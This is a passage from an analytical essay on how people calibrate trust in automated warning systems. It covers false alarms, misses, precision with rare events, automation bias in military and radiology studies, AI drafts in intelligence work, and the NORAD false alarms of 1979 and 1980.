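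In a 2007 experiment by Dixon, Wickens and Jason McCarley, students in a flight simulator used one of two aids that were each right 60% of the time. According to Rein, Masalonis and colleagues (2012), in *Separation Management*, one aid caught every problem but had an 80% false-alarm rate, while the other had no false alarms but caught only 20% of problems. Misses reduced only reliance, but false alarms reduced both compliance and reliance. People using the aid with false alarms became less willing to trust it when it was silent, even though it never missed a problem.

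One explanation is that people notice a false alarm immediately but may never find out about a miss. In *On the Relation Between Reliance and Compliance* (2012), Wiczorek, Meyer and Guenzler tried to remove this difference by telling 60 students after each answer whether they had been right. The students looked for the digit 3 in blurred images, after a red light for "threat" or a green one for "no threat". In two groups the green light was correct 90% of the time, but the red light was correct 75% of the time in one group and 95% in the other. Only the group with the more accurate red light relied on the green one. In the other two groups, the green light was correct 75% of the time in one and 95% in the other, and this difference had no significant effect on compliance with the red light.

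False alarms seemed to reduce reliance even when misses were just as visible. But each group had only about 15 people, too few to rule out a modest effect of misses on compliance. Wiczorek and colleagues suggest that the asymmetry arises because people may fear causing a miss more than a false alarm, so any loss of trust reduces their reliance. The experiment did not test this explanation.

In *Automation error bias, trust, and dependence behaviors*, Jackson, Sato and colleagues (2026) also made misses and false alarms equally noticeable. Sixty-eight people monitored simulated drones with a collision-avoidance aid. Those whose aid tended to miss collisions complied more with its alarms, while those whose aid tended to give false alarms relied more on its silence. Yet both kinds of error lowered trust ratings by a similar amount. A manager who only asks analysts how much they trust a system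 therefore can't tell whether they are more likely to ignore its alarms or to keep checking when it is quiet.

These results don't necessarily conflict. False alarms could have reduced reliance in the drone experiment, but less than misses did. Most likely, misses mainly reduce reliance, while false alarms mainly reduce compliance but also make some people doubt the system when it is silent.

People may also respond to the relative increase in errors. In a 2010 experiment by Gérard and Manzey, unquestioning compliance fell by about a quarter when false alarms rose from 10% to 30% of alarms. Unquestioning reliance fell by about as much when misses rose from 2% to 7% of silences. Similar relative increases therefore had similar effects, although false alarms rose by 20 percentage points and misses by only five.

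### When false alarms do little harm

A lower alarm threshold can be worthwhile even if it makes people comply with alarms less. In *Dual-Task Performance Consequences of Imperfect Alerting Associated With a Cockpit Display* (2007), Wickens and Colcombe had student pilots keep a cursor on target while watching for aircraft on a collision course. The alert system produced about as many misses as false alarms in one experiment, and four false alarms for every miss in another. With more false alarms, the pilots complied less, but they kept the cursor on target better and judged conflicts more accurately.

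But conflicts made up more than half of the cases. By the paper's counts for the simple on-off alert, lowering the threshold reduced the share of alerts that were correct only from 78% to 72%, while raising the share of silences that were correct from 71% to 82%. If one aircraft in 1,000 had been on a collision course, silence would have been correct more than 99.9% of the time at either threshold, so lowering the threshold could hardly have made it more reassuring.

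The time each check takes also affects how people respond to alarms. In Zuniga, McCurry and Trafton, *A Process Model of Trust in Automation* (2014), 60 students operated a simulated mining drill and switched to another window when an alarm signalled that a cart was ready. The four versions of the alarm had the same sensitivity, with hit rates from 67% to 91% and false-alarm rates from 3% to 15%. Students answered about 97% of alarms, with no significant difference between versions. Looking at the cart took a few seconds away from drilling, which earned 3 points a second, while a correct response earned 100 points. Students had little reason to ignore an alarm that was usually right, so their behaviour is weak evidence of how analysts would respond in a SOC where each check takes ten minutes and few alerts are real.

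*Effect Of False Alarm Rate On Pilot Use And Trust Of Automation* (Cafarelli and Hansman, 1998) tested US Air Force F-16 pilots on combat and non-combat missions in a realistic simulator. Their missile-warning sensor had two levels of automation and three false-alarm rates. As the false-alarm rate rose, the pilots trusted the sensor less, preferred less automation and reacted more slowly to its alarms, and more missiles hit their aircraft. The increase in reaction time became smaller at higher false-alarm rates, which suggests that the first false alarms may have done the most harm.

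Even pilots with little trust in the sensor preferred some automation to none. Spotting a missile unaided was so hard, and missing one so dangerous, that even a poor warning was worth having. The higher level of automation improved survival in the scenarios tested. If it did so even at the highest false-alarm rate, the pilots who chose less automation gave up protection because they distrusted the sensor too much.

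### Can an aid be worse than none?

An unreliable aid can harm people's performance if they follow its bad advice or waste time on it instead of ignoring it. In 2007, Wickens and Dixon tried to find the reliability below which this harm outweighs the benefit. They collected 35 comparisons from 16 studies between people working with an imperfect aid and people working alone. They scored each comparison +1 if the aid significantly improved performance, −1 if it significantly reduced it and 0 if there was no significant difference, with scores of 2 or −2 in a few cases. They then fitted a line relating these scores to the aids' reliability. The line crossed zero at 70% reliability, with a 95% confidence interval of 63% to 77%.

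Designers sometimes treat 70% or 75% reliability as a minimum, but the evidence for a precise cut-off is weak. Rein and colleagues repeated the analysis for the US Federal Aviation Administration, using the size of each effect instead of whether it was significant. Their 34 comparisons from 12 studies gave a crossover at 65%, with an interval from 39% to 72%. Only two of the studies found that aids made performance worse, and without them there would have been no crossover to estimate. Both came from the same research group and used similar flight simulations in which the aid helped with a secondary task. Bartlett and McCarley's later paper, *Ironic efficiency in automation-aided signal detection*, tested aids that were 60%, 85% or 96% reliable and found that the 85% and 96% aids improved performance. That result is consistent with a crossover below 85% but doesn't show where it is.

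The bigger problem for warning analysts is how these studies define reliability. It is the share of all cases that the aid gets right, including every correct silence:

> reliability = (hits + correct silences) ÷ all cases

This is the same measure of accuracy that made Finley's tornado forecasts look worse than never forecasting a tornado. Analysts can learn very little about alarms from it when events are rare.

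| System | Reliability | Precision if half of cases are events | Precision if 1 in 10,000 is an event |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| **70% hit rate, 30% false-alarm rate** | 70% | 70% | 0.02% |
| **99% hit rate, 1% false-alarm rate** | 99% | 99% | 1% |

Rein and colleagues ran into this problem with a program that predicts when aircraft will come too close to each other. With the same alarms, the program scored above the crossover range when they counted a large number of correct silences and below it when they counted none.

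An aid with low precision can still improve performance. Rein and colleagues reviewed a detection experiment by Hitchcock and colleagues in which an aid with a 40% hit rate and 40% precision did so. Across the studies in their review, Rein and colleagues found no statistically reliable relationship between an aid's precision and its benefit. To decide whether to keep a detector, a security operations center should compare how many attacks analysts find with and without it in the same amount of working time. The fact that only 5% of its alerts are real isn't enough reason to switch it off, and a supplier's report of 95% reliability isn't enough reason to keep it.

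### What 20 false alarms can show

Suppose analysts investigate all of a new system's first 20 alarms and find no real event. If the alarms are independent and precision is *p*, the chance of this is (1 − *p*)<sup>20</sup>.

| If the true precision is | Chance that all 20 alarms are false |
|---:|---:|
| 50% | 1 in a million |
| 14% | 5% |
| 10% | 12% |
| 1% | 82% |
| 0.1% | 98% |

The analysts can rule out a precision of 50% and conclude that it is probably below 14%, but they can't tell whether it is 10%, 1% or 0.1%. The difference matters because a 1% chance of an attack can be enough to justify a check or a quiet precaution. It would take about 300 false alarms in a row to show with the same confidence that precision was below 1%, and about 3,000 to show it was below 0.1%.

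The analysts' prior beliefs also matter. Suppose they had thought it equally likely that precision was 10% or 0.1%, for an average of about 5%. The 20 false alarms are eight times more likely at 0.1% precision, so the probability of that lower precision rises from 50% to 89%, and the expected precision falls from 5% to 1.2%. They should trust the next alarm about a quarter as much as the first, but they should still check it if a 1.2% chance of it being real is worth checking.

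This reasoning assumes that the alarms had separate causes. If one loose cable set off all 20, they are closer to a single observation, and repairing the cable makes that observation mostly irrelevant. Analysts also can't learn the hit rate from this record, because either no event occurred for the system to detect, or one occurred between alarms and the system missed it.

But analysts can estimate the false-alarm rate fairly well from the false alarms, as long as someone recorded how long the system was running. Twenty false alarms in 2,000 hours is a rate of 1% per hour, with a 95% interval of roughly 0.6% to 1.5%. Suppose tests show a hit rate of 90%, and analysts put the base rate at one event in 10,000 hours. Bayes' rule then gives a precision of about 0.9%. If a crisis makes an event ten times more likely, precision rises to about 8%, even though the system's record hasn't changed.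 An analyst who learned from the quiet months that alarms are "always false" could not make that adjustment.

### Learning from very few events

A SOC with 100 alerts a day can collect 300 in three days, and some of its rules will catch enough real attacks for analysts to estimate precision directly. A government that received five formal warnings of invasion a year would need 60 years to collect 300. By then, the system, its sources and the opponents would all have changed, and warnings that deterred an attack would still look like false alarms. The hit rate is even harder to estimate. If a system detected four of the last five crises, its true hit rate could be from about 28% to 99%.

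Strategic analysts therefore can't develop well-calibrated trust just by using a system for years. Even ideal feedback may not be enough. In the experiment with blurred images, half of the 280 images contained a target, and students learned the answer after each one. The two groups with the most accurate lights still ended with a *d′* of 2.4, when obeying the lights would have given them 3.0. Wiczorek and colleagues concluded that the students gave the lights too little weight. An analyst who sees one real case every few years has far less chance of getting the weight right by intuition.

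An agency can better judge a warning system by estimating its false-alarm rate and hit rate separately, using whatever evidence is plentiful for each. Quiet periods are common, so the agency can measure the false-alarm rate by running the system on data from years and borders where nothing happened. To estimate the hit rate, it can replay past crises using only the reports available at the time, or have a team plant realistic signs of an attack during an exercise. The agency should fix the indicators and thresholds before these tests, since anyone who chooses them after studying the 1973 war can easily build a system that predicts it. Replays are a particular problem for language models, because their training data may include accounts of how the crisis ended.

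Tests like these probably give too high a hit rate, because exercise planners don't hide their preparations the way a real enemy would. Analysts can allow for this by also calculating precision with a lower hit rate. This doubt, like the possibility that an enemy will learn to evade the system, should affect their reliance on silence far more than their compliance with alarms.

An agency can also ask the system to forecast related events that happen more often, such as border clashes, large exercises or call-ups of reservists. With 200 forecasts a year, the agency can check whether events given a 20% chance happen about 20% of the time. If the system fails this test, analysts have good reason to doubt its estimates of invasion. Passing is weaker evidence that those estimates are reliable, because an invasion may have different causes and its planners will try harder to hide it.

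For the remaining uncertainty, analysts have to rely on the system's process and purpose. They can ask which sources the system reads, whether an opponent could fake them, and whether the designers built the system for this kind of crisis. Lee and See warn that trust based on how something normally works can collapse when conditions become abnormal, which is when strategic warning matters most. Analysts should write down in advance which conditions would make the system unreliable, such as the loss of a satellite or a sudden change in how an opponent communicates. Otherwise they would have to decide during a crisis whether an unusual alarm meant the opponent had changed its behaviour or the system had stopped working.

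## Weighing an alarm against one's own evidence

An analyst can judge roughly how reliable a system's alarms are from its record. But the analyst usually has other evidence, which may conflict with the alarm. A radar operator may think a track is an airliner when the system labels it hostile. The operator could show automation bias by following the system or algorithm aversion by overruling it. Writers on military AI have worried mainly about automation bias. The few experiments on soldiers and officer cadets have found less of it than those writers feared, and one found the opposite.

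### Identifying aircraft with advice

*Bending the Automation Bias Curve* (Horowitz and Kahn, 2023) reports a 2022 survey of about 1,000 adults in each of nine countries, including the United States, China and Russia. Participants used the shape of an aircraft's wings, wing tips and tail to decide whether it belonged to their own country's military or an enemy's. After five untimed practice rounds with feedback, each person judged ten aircraft, with 7 or 10 seconds for each and some features hidden. In most rounds, an adviser then suggested an answer, and the person could keep or change their own. The survey described the adviser as either an AI algorithm or a human analyst, and as either extensively tested or still undergoing testing. The advice was correct or incorrect at random.

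People changed their answers in 23% of the rounds with advice. Random advice would contradict them about half the time, so they probably switched in nearly half of all disagreements. That much deference can be reasonable for someone who is nearly guessing and believes the adviser is better, and people had averaged only 53% correct in practice, when guessing would have given 50%. People who got every practice round right changed their answers in 18% of rounds with AI advice, compared with over 25% for those who got none right.

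Horowitz and Kahn estimated how likely people were to change an answer after AI advice, depending on their background in AI (knowledge, familiarity and experience). The chance was 20% for people with the least background, 25% for those in the middle and 16% for those with the most. They interpret this as aversion to AI among novices, overconfidence in AI among people who know a little, and sounder judgment among people who know a lot.

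Changing an answer isn't necessarily an error, so the curve alone can't show whose judgment was sound. Better evidence is that, among people who did badly during practice, the share of changes that corrected a mistake rose from about 50% to nearly 70% as AI background increased. The upper end of the curve also depends on few people, because only 25 of roughly 9,000 answered both AI knowledge questions correctly.

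### The West Point comparison

In May 2025, 236 cadets at West Point, the US Army's officer academy, did the same task. *What is Human in Judgment?* (Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin, 2026) compares them with the 702 civilians in the earlier survey who were 25 or younger and had attended university. The cadets changed their answers a little more than half as often as the civilians. The paper's text gives the rates as 6.5% for cadets and 11.6% for civilians, while its tables give 14% and 23%, but the ratios are similar.

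Kahn and colleagues looked for automation bias only in the easier rounds, in which people could see enough of the aircraft to check the AI's advice.

| | Civilians | Cadets |
|---|---:|---:|
| **Correct answers in practice** | 52% | 77% |
| **Followed wrong advice, as a share of all easy rounds with AI advice** | 9.0% | 3.9% |
| **Followed wrong advice, as a share of easy rounds with wrong AI advice (adjusted estimate)** | 18.2% | 8.3% |
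| **Kept their answer when the advice was right, as a share of all easy rounds with AI advice** | 45.1% | 44.4% |

The adjusted estimate controls for practice score, AI background, attitudes to AI, age and sex. It is the more useful of the two rates for wrong advice, because people can follow wrong advice only in rounds where the advice is wrong.

The paper calls the last row "algorithm aversion" and concludes that the groups hardly differed. But the row seems to include people who already agreed with the AI. The 702 civilians had about 1,580 easy rounds with AI advice, and the paper's percentages are shares of 1,592 rounds, so the paper can't have excluded the rounds where the person and the AI agreed. If half the advice was correct, both groups kept their answers in about 90% of the rounds with correct advice. In many of those rounds, the person must have already had the right answer, so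 the AI's advice gave them nothing to reject.

A rough correction is to assume that each group was as accurate in the easy rounds as in practice. Civilians would then have rejected correct advice that contradicted them about 80% of the time, and cadets about half the time. These figures are illustrative, since time pressure probably reduced accuracy. But the cadets may have been better than the civilians at accepting good advice as well as at rejecting bad advice, and the paper's measure would not have shown this.

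The cadets also changed their answers nearly twice as often when the survey described the adviser as extensively tested (8.5% of rounds, against 4.6% when it didn't), while the description made little difference to the civilians. Giving more weight to a tested adviser is sensible, though it couldn't have helped here because the "tested" advice was no more accurate.

### Does training explain the gap?

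Defense One (2026) reported the cadets' results as a sign that West Point's efforts to teach them about AI "seemed to work". Kahn and colleagues are more careful, saying they think training probably helped but can't prove it.

Skill at the task could also explain the gap. Cadets who could recognise the aircraft needed advice less, and Horowitz and Kahn had already found that people who did well in practice changed fewer answers. The gap remained after Kahn and colleagues adjusted for practice scores, which counts against this explanation but doesn't rule it out, because five practice rounds measure skill poorly. Someone who is right 77% of the time will get three or fewer out of five about a third of the time, so adjusting for the score removes only part of the effect of skill.

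The same analysis offers little evidence that AI education was the cause. The cadets scored much higher on AI background, but that background did not predict who followed wrong advice. If knowing about AI had protected the cadets, it should have protected knowledgeable civilians too. However, the background questions were crude, and military training could have helped in ways they didn't measure, such as by teaching cadets to stick to a decision under pressure.

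The civilians also took the survey earlier, in 2022, when ChatGPT was at most a month old, while the cadets had had more than two years to see chatbots make mistakes. Kahn and colleagues argue that the task doesn't depend on technological knowledge and that the average person's understanding of AI had probably changed little. Attitudes to machine advice may still have differed, even though the aircraft were the same. On balance, the civilians agreed that AI is more accurate than people, while the cadets disagreed. The cadets were also American and mostly male, had won places at a selective academy, and received a small amount of course credit for taking part.

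West Point could find out whether training works by training a random half of a class first and testing everyone before the other half is trained. So far, the comparison shows that one group of future officers was hard to mislead on a task they were good at.

### Approving strikes

*Black Box Warfare* (*Journal of Conflict Resolution*, July 2026) studied a decision with far higher stakes, whether to approve a military strike. Ryan Shandler, Yahli Shereshevsky and Michael Gross built a replica of a military AI targeting system and ran two experiments with 2,015 Israeli military personnel. According to Shereshevsky's summary in *The Effect of Military AI on Contemporary Battlefields* (2026), participants were more willing to approve a strike when the information came from human intelligence officers rather than the AI system, especially when the strike would cause a lot of civilian harm. Giving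 participants more detailed information eliminated the difference.

The paper calls this algorithm aversion, but preferring the human source is a mistake only if that source is no more reliable than the AI. The stronger effect in high-harm cases could also come from ordinary caution. Suppose an officer thinks a human-sourced target is 90% likely to be correct and an AI-sourced one 80%. If a strike requires 60% confidence when it would cause little civilian harm and 85% when it would cause a lot, the officer approves both targets in the first case but only the human-sourced one in the second. The officer distrusts the AI equally in both cases, but that distrust changes the decision only when the threshold is high.

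Participants compared two sources, so the results also can't show whether they approved too many strikes overall. Someone who defers too much to human intelligence officers and slightly less to a machine would look averse to algorithms in this experiment. In a comment on Schneier's *AI for Military Support* (2026), which reprints the paper's abstract, a reader adds that participants who felt more vengeful towards the adversary approved more strikes. Vengefulness could matter more in a war than the source of the recommendation.

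### Reports of rapid approval in war

Press accounts of the war in Gaza describe very different behaviour. Fortune (2024) recounts April 2024 reporting by the Israeli publications +972 and Local Call on Lavender, an AI system that identified suspected militants. *Black Box Warfare* cites reports that Lavender identified more than 37,000 targets in the first weeks of the war and that many operators approved its suggestions in as little as 20 seconds.

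The Israeli military disputes this picture. It says its tools have made targeting more accurate, and an intelligence official said an officer must sign off on every recommendation, according to a Washington Post article republished by the NZ Herald. A required signature doesn't show how carefully anyone checked. Citing later reporting, Kahn and colleagues argue that the claim that operators had only seconds was probably wrong, and that Lavender's use reflected the level of confidence commanders chose to accept.

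Even if the 20-second approvals happened, they wouldn't prove automation bias. At ten minutes each, checking 37,000 suggestions would take about 6,200 hours, or about 15 days for 50 officers working eight hours a day. An army could assign that many people, so very short checks would suggest that commanders had accepted a certain rate of error, whether or not the operators trusted the machine. An operator could doubt a recommendation and still approve it because it met the rules. Training operators to be more sceptical wouldn't fix this, because the commanders set the rules.

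Speed is a poor measure of scrutiny in other wars too. Georgia Tech (2026) cites a report that American forces, with help from AI, struck 1,000 targets in the first 24 hours of the attack on Iran. That averages one every 86 seconds, but many people were working at once and may have studied some of the targets long before. The pressure may increase later. In Washington Technology's *The real danger of military AI isn’t killer robots* (2026), a former senior military official says that after about two weeks, forces begin to run out of prepared targets and demand new ones.

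A survey can show how the source of a recommendation affects a decision, because the researchers assign the source at random and keep everything else the same. Researchers can't use it to tell how often officers would approve strikes on duty, where they may have a queue of targets, a commander waiting and no time to think. Participants also know they are in a study. If this makes everyone more cautious, the comparison between human and AI sources may still be sound, but it would be biased if two years of press coverage had made Israeli personnel particularly wary of appearing to obey a machine.

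Short surveys also don't give people time to become complacent. Kahn and colleagues cite a review that found more automation bias when a system was consistently accurate than when its accuracy varied. Cadets who saw ten aircraft had not had months of correct advice. Shereshevsky himself calls *Black Box Warfare* a single study with clear limitations, and argues that the speed at which AI can generate targets is dangerous even if nobody trusts the AI too much.

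### What radiologists did with AI predictions

Unlike these experiments, *Combining Human Expertise with Artificial Intelligence* (Agarwal, Moehring and colleagues, 2026) measured how much weight people should have given the advice. In the study, 227 professional radiologists estimated the chance that patients had various chest conditions. They always saw the X-ray, and sometimes also saw an AI program's probabilities, the patient's clinical history, or both. Agarwal and colleagues compared their answers with the combined judgment of five experienced chest specialists, which is a good standard but not proof of what each patient had.

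The AI was more accurate than 78% of the radiologists, yet seeing its predictions didn't improve their average performance, while seeing the clinical history did. The radiologists' estimates did move towards the AI's predictions. Seeing the predictions improved their performance when the AI was very confident and worsened it when the AI was uncertain. The predictions also helped when the radiologists were unsure of their own assessments and did harm when they were confident in them.

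Someone using Bayes' rule correctly would never do worse on average with extra information. The model that best fitted the radiologists' answers contained two errors. To describe them, the rule for updating the odds needs one more term, a weight *w*:

> odds after the alarm = odds from one's own evidence × (likelihood ratio of the alarm)<sup>*w*</sup>

An analyst who gives the alarm a weight of 1 uses it in full, and one who gives it a weight of 0 ignores it. Agarwal and colleagues call a weight below 1 automation neglect and a weight above 1 automation bias. Their use of "automation bias" is broader than usual because it doesn't require the system to be wrong. The radiologists' first error was automation neglect. On its own, this would only have reduced the benefit of the AI, because a person who adjusts their judgment too little in the right direction still gains something.

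The radiologists' second error was to treat the AI's prediction as independent of what they had seen, although both came largely from the same X-ray. This error explains how the AI could do harm. To avoid it, radiologists would need to ask how informative the prediction is among patients whose X-rays they would read the same way.

Because of these errors, Agarwal and colleagues calculate that most cases should go either to a radiologist alone or to the AI alone. Far more would go to a radiologist with AI assistance if radiologists combined the two sources correctly. Dividing cases this way requires a record of whether people or the AI handle each kind of case better. A SOC could build such a record, but a strategic-warning agency would have too few real crises to do so.

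### Counting the same report twice

A warning analyst can easily make the same two errors. Of 10,000 hypothetical months of tension on a border, 100 end in an attack. A report that troops have drawn live ammunition arrives in 50 of those 100 months and in 495 of the other 9,900. The report is ten times as likely in a month that ends in an attack, and it raises the chance of an attack from 1% to about 9% (50 of 545).

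The agency also has a warning system that reads the same reports, along with satellite data the analyst hasn't seen. It raises an alarm in 60 of the 100 months before an attack and in 594 of the quiet ones. Its likelihood ratio is also 10.

This month the report arrives and the alarm sounds. An analyst who multiplies the odds by 10 for the report and by 10 again for the alarm will put the chance of attack at 50%. Each figure is accurate on its own, but using both overstates the chance because the report often sets off the alarm by itself. Suppose that, among months with the report, the alarm sounds in 45 of the 50 months before an attack and in 297 of the 495 quiet months. The chance of attack after both is then 45 in 342, or 13%. Once the analyst knows about the report, the alarm should multiply the odds by only 1.5.

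In months without the report, the alarm sounds in 15 of the 50 that precede an attack and 297 of the 9,405 that don't. An alarm in one of these months raises the chance of attack from 0.5% to 4.8%, about ninefold, because it must be responding to something the analyst hasn't seen.

The last column of the next table adds an analyst who also gives every alarm half its proper weight (*w* = 0.5). This analyst multiplies the odds by about 3.2, the square root of 10.

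| | Chance of attack before the alarm | Correct chance after the alarm | Treating the alarm as independent | Treating it as independent at half weight |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| **The analyst has the report** | 9% | 13% | 50% | 24% |
| **No report has arrived** | 0.5% | 4.8% | 5.0% | 1.7% |

The half-weight analyst trusts the system too much when it repeats known information and too little when it detects something new. Over many months, the two errors could partly cancel, so the analyst's average estimate might look reasonable. A manager who told this analyst to trust the system more would correct the error in the second row but make the error in the first much worse.

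The analyst could improve on the 13% estimate by finding out what caused the alarm. The agency may be able to run the system again without the report. Assuming the satellite data are independent of the report, the chance of attack is then about 49% if the alarm still sounds and about 10% if it doesn't. If the agency can't rerun the system, the analyst can still ask how often such a report would set off the alarm when no attack was coming.

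### Why the experiments seem to disagree

The experiments disagree partly because they measured different things.

| Study | Who took part | Task and stakes | What it measured | Main result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Horowitz and Kahn** | About 9,000 adults in nine countries | Identifying aircraft; no real consequences | Changes of answer after advice | 23% of rounds, with fewer changes among people who were good at the task |
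| **Kahn and colleagues** | 236 cadets and 702 civilians | The same | Following wrong AI advice and keeping an answer when the AI was right | Cadets misled less than half as often |
| ***Black Box Warfare*** | 2,015 Israeli military personnel | Approving simulated strikes that could kill civilians | Approval with AI and human sources | Less approval with AI, especially when civilian harm was high |
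| **Agarwal and colleagues** | 227 radiologists | Diagnosing past patients from X-rays | Weight given to AI, compared with Bayes' rule | Too little weight, and double-counting of shared evidence |

The same person can follow some wrong advice, reject a lot of right advice and prefer a human source. Calling some of these results evidence for automation bias and others evidence for algorithm aversion makes them look more contradictory than they are.

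Confidence and stakes probably explain much of the remaining difference. People lean on advice when they are unsure, as the civilians were about aircraft, and resist it when they are confident or when it recommends something terrible that they can't undo. By the cost rule, a 1% chance of attack justifies a warning analyst in treating an alarm as a reason to check another source but not as a reason to mobilise, even though this may look inconsistent in an experiment.

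The radiology result is the most useful of the four for warning work. It is the only one that compares how people used a system with what the system was worth, and overlapping sources are at least as common in intelligence as in medicine. However, the radiologists received a probability for each patient and judged fairly common conditions. Nobody seems to have run the same experiment with intelligence analysts and rare events.

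### Generative AI and analysts' reasoning

Overlap between the system's evidence and the analyst's is harder to spot when the system writes prose. A language model's draft may draw on the same dozen reports the analyst has read but sound like a colleague's opinion. According to Semafor's *CIA creates first intelligence report written without humans* (2026), the CIA has used AI to produce an intelligence report with no human involvement, and its deputy director said all of the agency's analytic platforms would have AI "co-workers" within two years.

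The CIA's journal, *Studies in Intelligence*, has published both hopeful and cautious articles on the subject. In *Emergent Intelligence*, Grunspan, Smith and VanderVeen (2025), a retired CIA officer and two of the agency's strategists, predict that officers will first check the output of AI systems, then develop hypotheses with them, and finally work with them as strategic partners. They want agencies to build trust in AI-generated insights but acknowledge that their ideas depend on substantial advances in the technology.

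Malphurs (2026), in *We Have Been Here Before*, describes an informal test in which a senior CIA analyst gave a language model a 1960 article about computers from the journal. He asked the model to compare the article with current debates about AI, rewrite it with "AI" in place of "computer", and later help draft his own essay. The model was fast and good at comparing texts, but it made arguments sound more complete than they were and was "more comfortable sounding authoritative than admitting uncertainty". He concluded that it was useful only under supervision, and warned that readers easily mistake orderly paragraphs for judgment.

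Neither article measures how an analyst's estimates change after reading an AI draft. Malphurs's warning about fluent prose is plausible, but it comes from one person writing about history without a deadline or an adversary. The border example showed the weakness in the case for more trust. Analysts who trust the system more will make better use of information only it has found, but they will also overestimate the danger more when it repeats a report they have already counted.

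The same problem can affect a whole office. According to Washington Technology, an Air Force Research Laboratory paper warns that widespread use of language models can make people's thinking more alike. In Mandel's experiment, averaging the estimates of two or three analysts improved accuracy partly because the analysts made different mistakes. Analysts who start from the same draft are more likely to share its mistakes. An office could keep some of the benefit of averaging by having each analyst write down a probability before opening the draft.

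## Checking an alarm when minutes count

An analyst with a day to spare can rerun a system without a particular report, or ask a colleague for a separate estimate. A duty officer with missiles on the screen has minutes, and can use only the checks that someone prepared in advance. Inquiries into past alarms keep praising the same few checks, or regretting that nobody made them:

1. Confirm that the sensor works and that its data are live.
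2. Look for evidence from a different physical source.
3. Ask whether the alarm fits the situation.
4. Name an observation that would disprove it.
5. Keep the response reversible while time remains.

A sensor can raise a false alarm even when it is working properly. In October 1960, an American radar in Greenland picked up echoes from the moon, and the warning system reported a missile attack, according to the National Security Archive's *The 3 A.M. Phone Call* (2012). Checking a second source helps only if the same problem can't affect both and the second source could have detected the event by now. For example, a radar that shows nothing doesn't rule out an attack if the missile would still be below its horizon.

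Whether an alarm fits the situation is the easiest check to get wrong, because almost anything can look like an attack during a crisis. Officers can guard against this by deciding what would disprove the alarm before they look for it. An officer can say, "If this is real, the coastal radar will show tracks within three minutes," and then check the radar. Precautions such as starting the bombers' engines require far less certainty than firing does, and they can give officers time for the other checks.

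Six cases show how the checks work, or fail, in practice.

| | What the machine showed | What else people knew | Time available | Who checked | What settled it |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| **NORAD, November 1979** | A mass attack, with over 200 submarine-launched missiles | Satellites and radars were working and showed nothing | Minutes | Duty officers at several command posts | Data direct from the sensors |
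| **NORAD, June 1980** | 2, then 200 submarine-launched missiles | Sensors showed nothing unusual | Minutes | Duty officers at several command posts | Data direct from the sensors |
| **Soviet satellites, September 1983** | Five missiles launched from the United States | The system was new; a real first strike would probably be larger | Minutes | Stanislav Petrov, the duty officer | His judgment at first, then the absence of missiles on radar |
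| **USS *Vincennes*, July 1988** | A climbing aircraft with a civilian-type code, and one stray military code | A gunfight with Iranian boats; warnings of an air attack | About 4 minutes after the captain heard of the aircraft | Console operators and an air-warfare officer | Nothing before firing; the ship's data tapes afterwards |
| **Patriot batteries, March–April 2003** | Friendly aircraft classified as enemy missiles | Coalition aircraft filled the sky | About 1 minute in the best-documented case | The battery crews | Nothing before firing; inquiries afterwards |
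| **Chinese ship, spring 2026** | A chatbot's finding that the cargo was parts for nuclear weapons | The cargo manifest | Unknown, but long enough to prepare a boarding | Officials, shortly before the boarding | A closer look at how the analyst had written the report |

### Two false attacks at NORAD

On 9 November 1979, software for testing NORAD's computers put a simulated Soviet attack on the live warning display. The simulation was meant to run on an off-line backup system, according to the US Space Force's *721st msg*, and NORAD could never reproduce exactly how the data reached the live display.

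*NORAD False Alarm* (Odom, 1979), a set of White House memos, includes Defense Secretary Harold Brown's explanation of the incident to President Jimmy Carter. The officers at NORAD could not immediately tell that the attack was fake, so they began alerting others. But the Pentagon's command centre and Strategic Air Command (SAC), which controlled the bombers and land-based missiles, also received data straight from the sensors. Within a minute, officers there noticed that the data didn't fit a mass attack. The satellites and radars were working, but the satellites showed no launches to match those on the display, and the radars had detected none of the supposed submarine-launched missiles.

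Brown wrote that officers had conclusively judged the attack false in under six minutes. The Air Force Historical Foundation's *November 9, 1979* says it took eight minutes for NORAD to be confident, perhaps because it counts to a later point. The direct lines from the sensors contributed much to that judgment. If the other command posts had seen only what NORAD's computers sent them, they would all have agreed that an attack was under way, because they would all have been looking at data from the same test program.

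Meanwhile, ten fighters and the President's airborne command post took off, though the President was not aboard. Kimball (2019) writes that American bomber and missile forces also went on full alert, but Brown told Carter that nobody had raised the alert level of any nuclear forces. Brown had reason to be reassuring, but his account is probably more reliable because he was writing to the President within two weeks of the event.

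In June 1980, a failing 46-cent chip corrupted the messages that NORAD's computers routinely sent to other command posts. These normally reported "000" missiles, but the chip replaced some of the zeros with twos, so SAC received reports of 2 missiles and then of 200. The Pentagon blamed the message design as well as the chip, because changing a single digit could turn a routine message into a warning of nuclear war. Bomber crews started their engines, and the airborne command post taxied into position but stayed on the ground. Commanders called off further action because the sensors showed nothing unusual.

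Three days later, while NORAD was running the computers to find the fault, there was another false warning. The White House's *Another False Tactical Warning of a Missile Attack* (1980) records that this time officers dealt with it without holding a threat assessment conference, although some bomber crews again started their engines.

Brown assured Carter that human safeguards left no chance of an irreversible mistake. But in a real attack by submarines close to the coast, the six-minute evaluation he cited could have ended after the first warheads landed. Both displays showed submarine-launched missiles, and the radar network that watched for these in the late 1960s gave only three to seven minutes' warning.

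The political scientist Scott Sagan also thought the outcome depended partly on luck, according to the National Security Archive's summary of his argument. If the Soviet Union had been testing missiles at the same moment, the sensors would have shown something. At the 1979 rate of about four routine conferences a day, the chance of another detection in any given six minutes was about 2%. One test missile wouldn't have looked like 200, but officers would no longer have had a clear contrast between a full display and empty sensors.

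Sagan also criticized officials for blaming cheap chips and wrong tapes, which let them avoid asking why the system allowed such small faults to spread so far. After the 1979 alarm, Brown wrote that new rules for the test computer had made a recurrence impossible. Seven months later, a different fault produced a similar false alarm. By then, Brown was telling Carter to expect another malfunction some day.

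A precaution may frighten the other side even if it can be reversed. Soviet leader Leonid Brezhnev complained to Carter about the 1979 alarm. When journalists asked whether an American alert could set off a Soviet one, a Pentagon official could only hope that Soviet safeguards were as good as American ones. Starting aircraft engines on the ground is less likely to frighten the other side than putting the aircraft in the air.

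### How much of the 1983 story is Petrov's own

In the best-known anecdote about these alarms, National Security Adviser Zbigniew Brzezinski's assistant phoned him at 3 a.m. to say that 2,200 missiles were on their way. Brzezinski was about to call Carter when the assistant rang again to say that other warning systems showed nothing. Robert Gates, later director of the CIA, published the story as Brzezinski had told it to him and dated it to November 1979. Kimball dates it to 3 June 1980, and notes by Brzezinski's assistant cast doubt on whether the call happened. The more famous Soviet case has a similar weakness.

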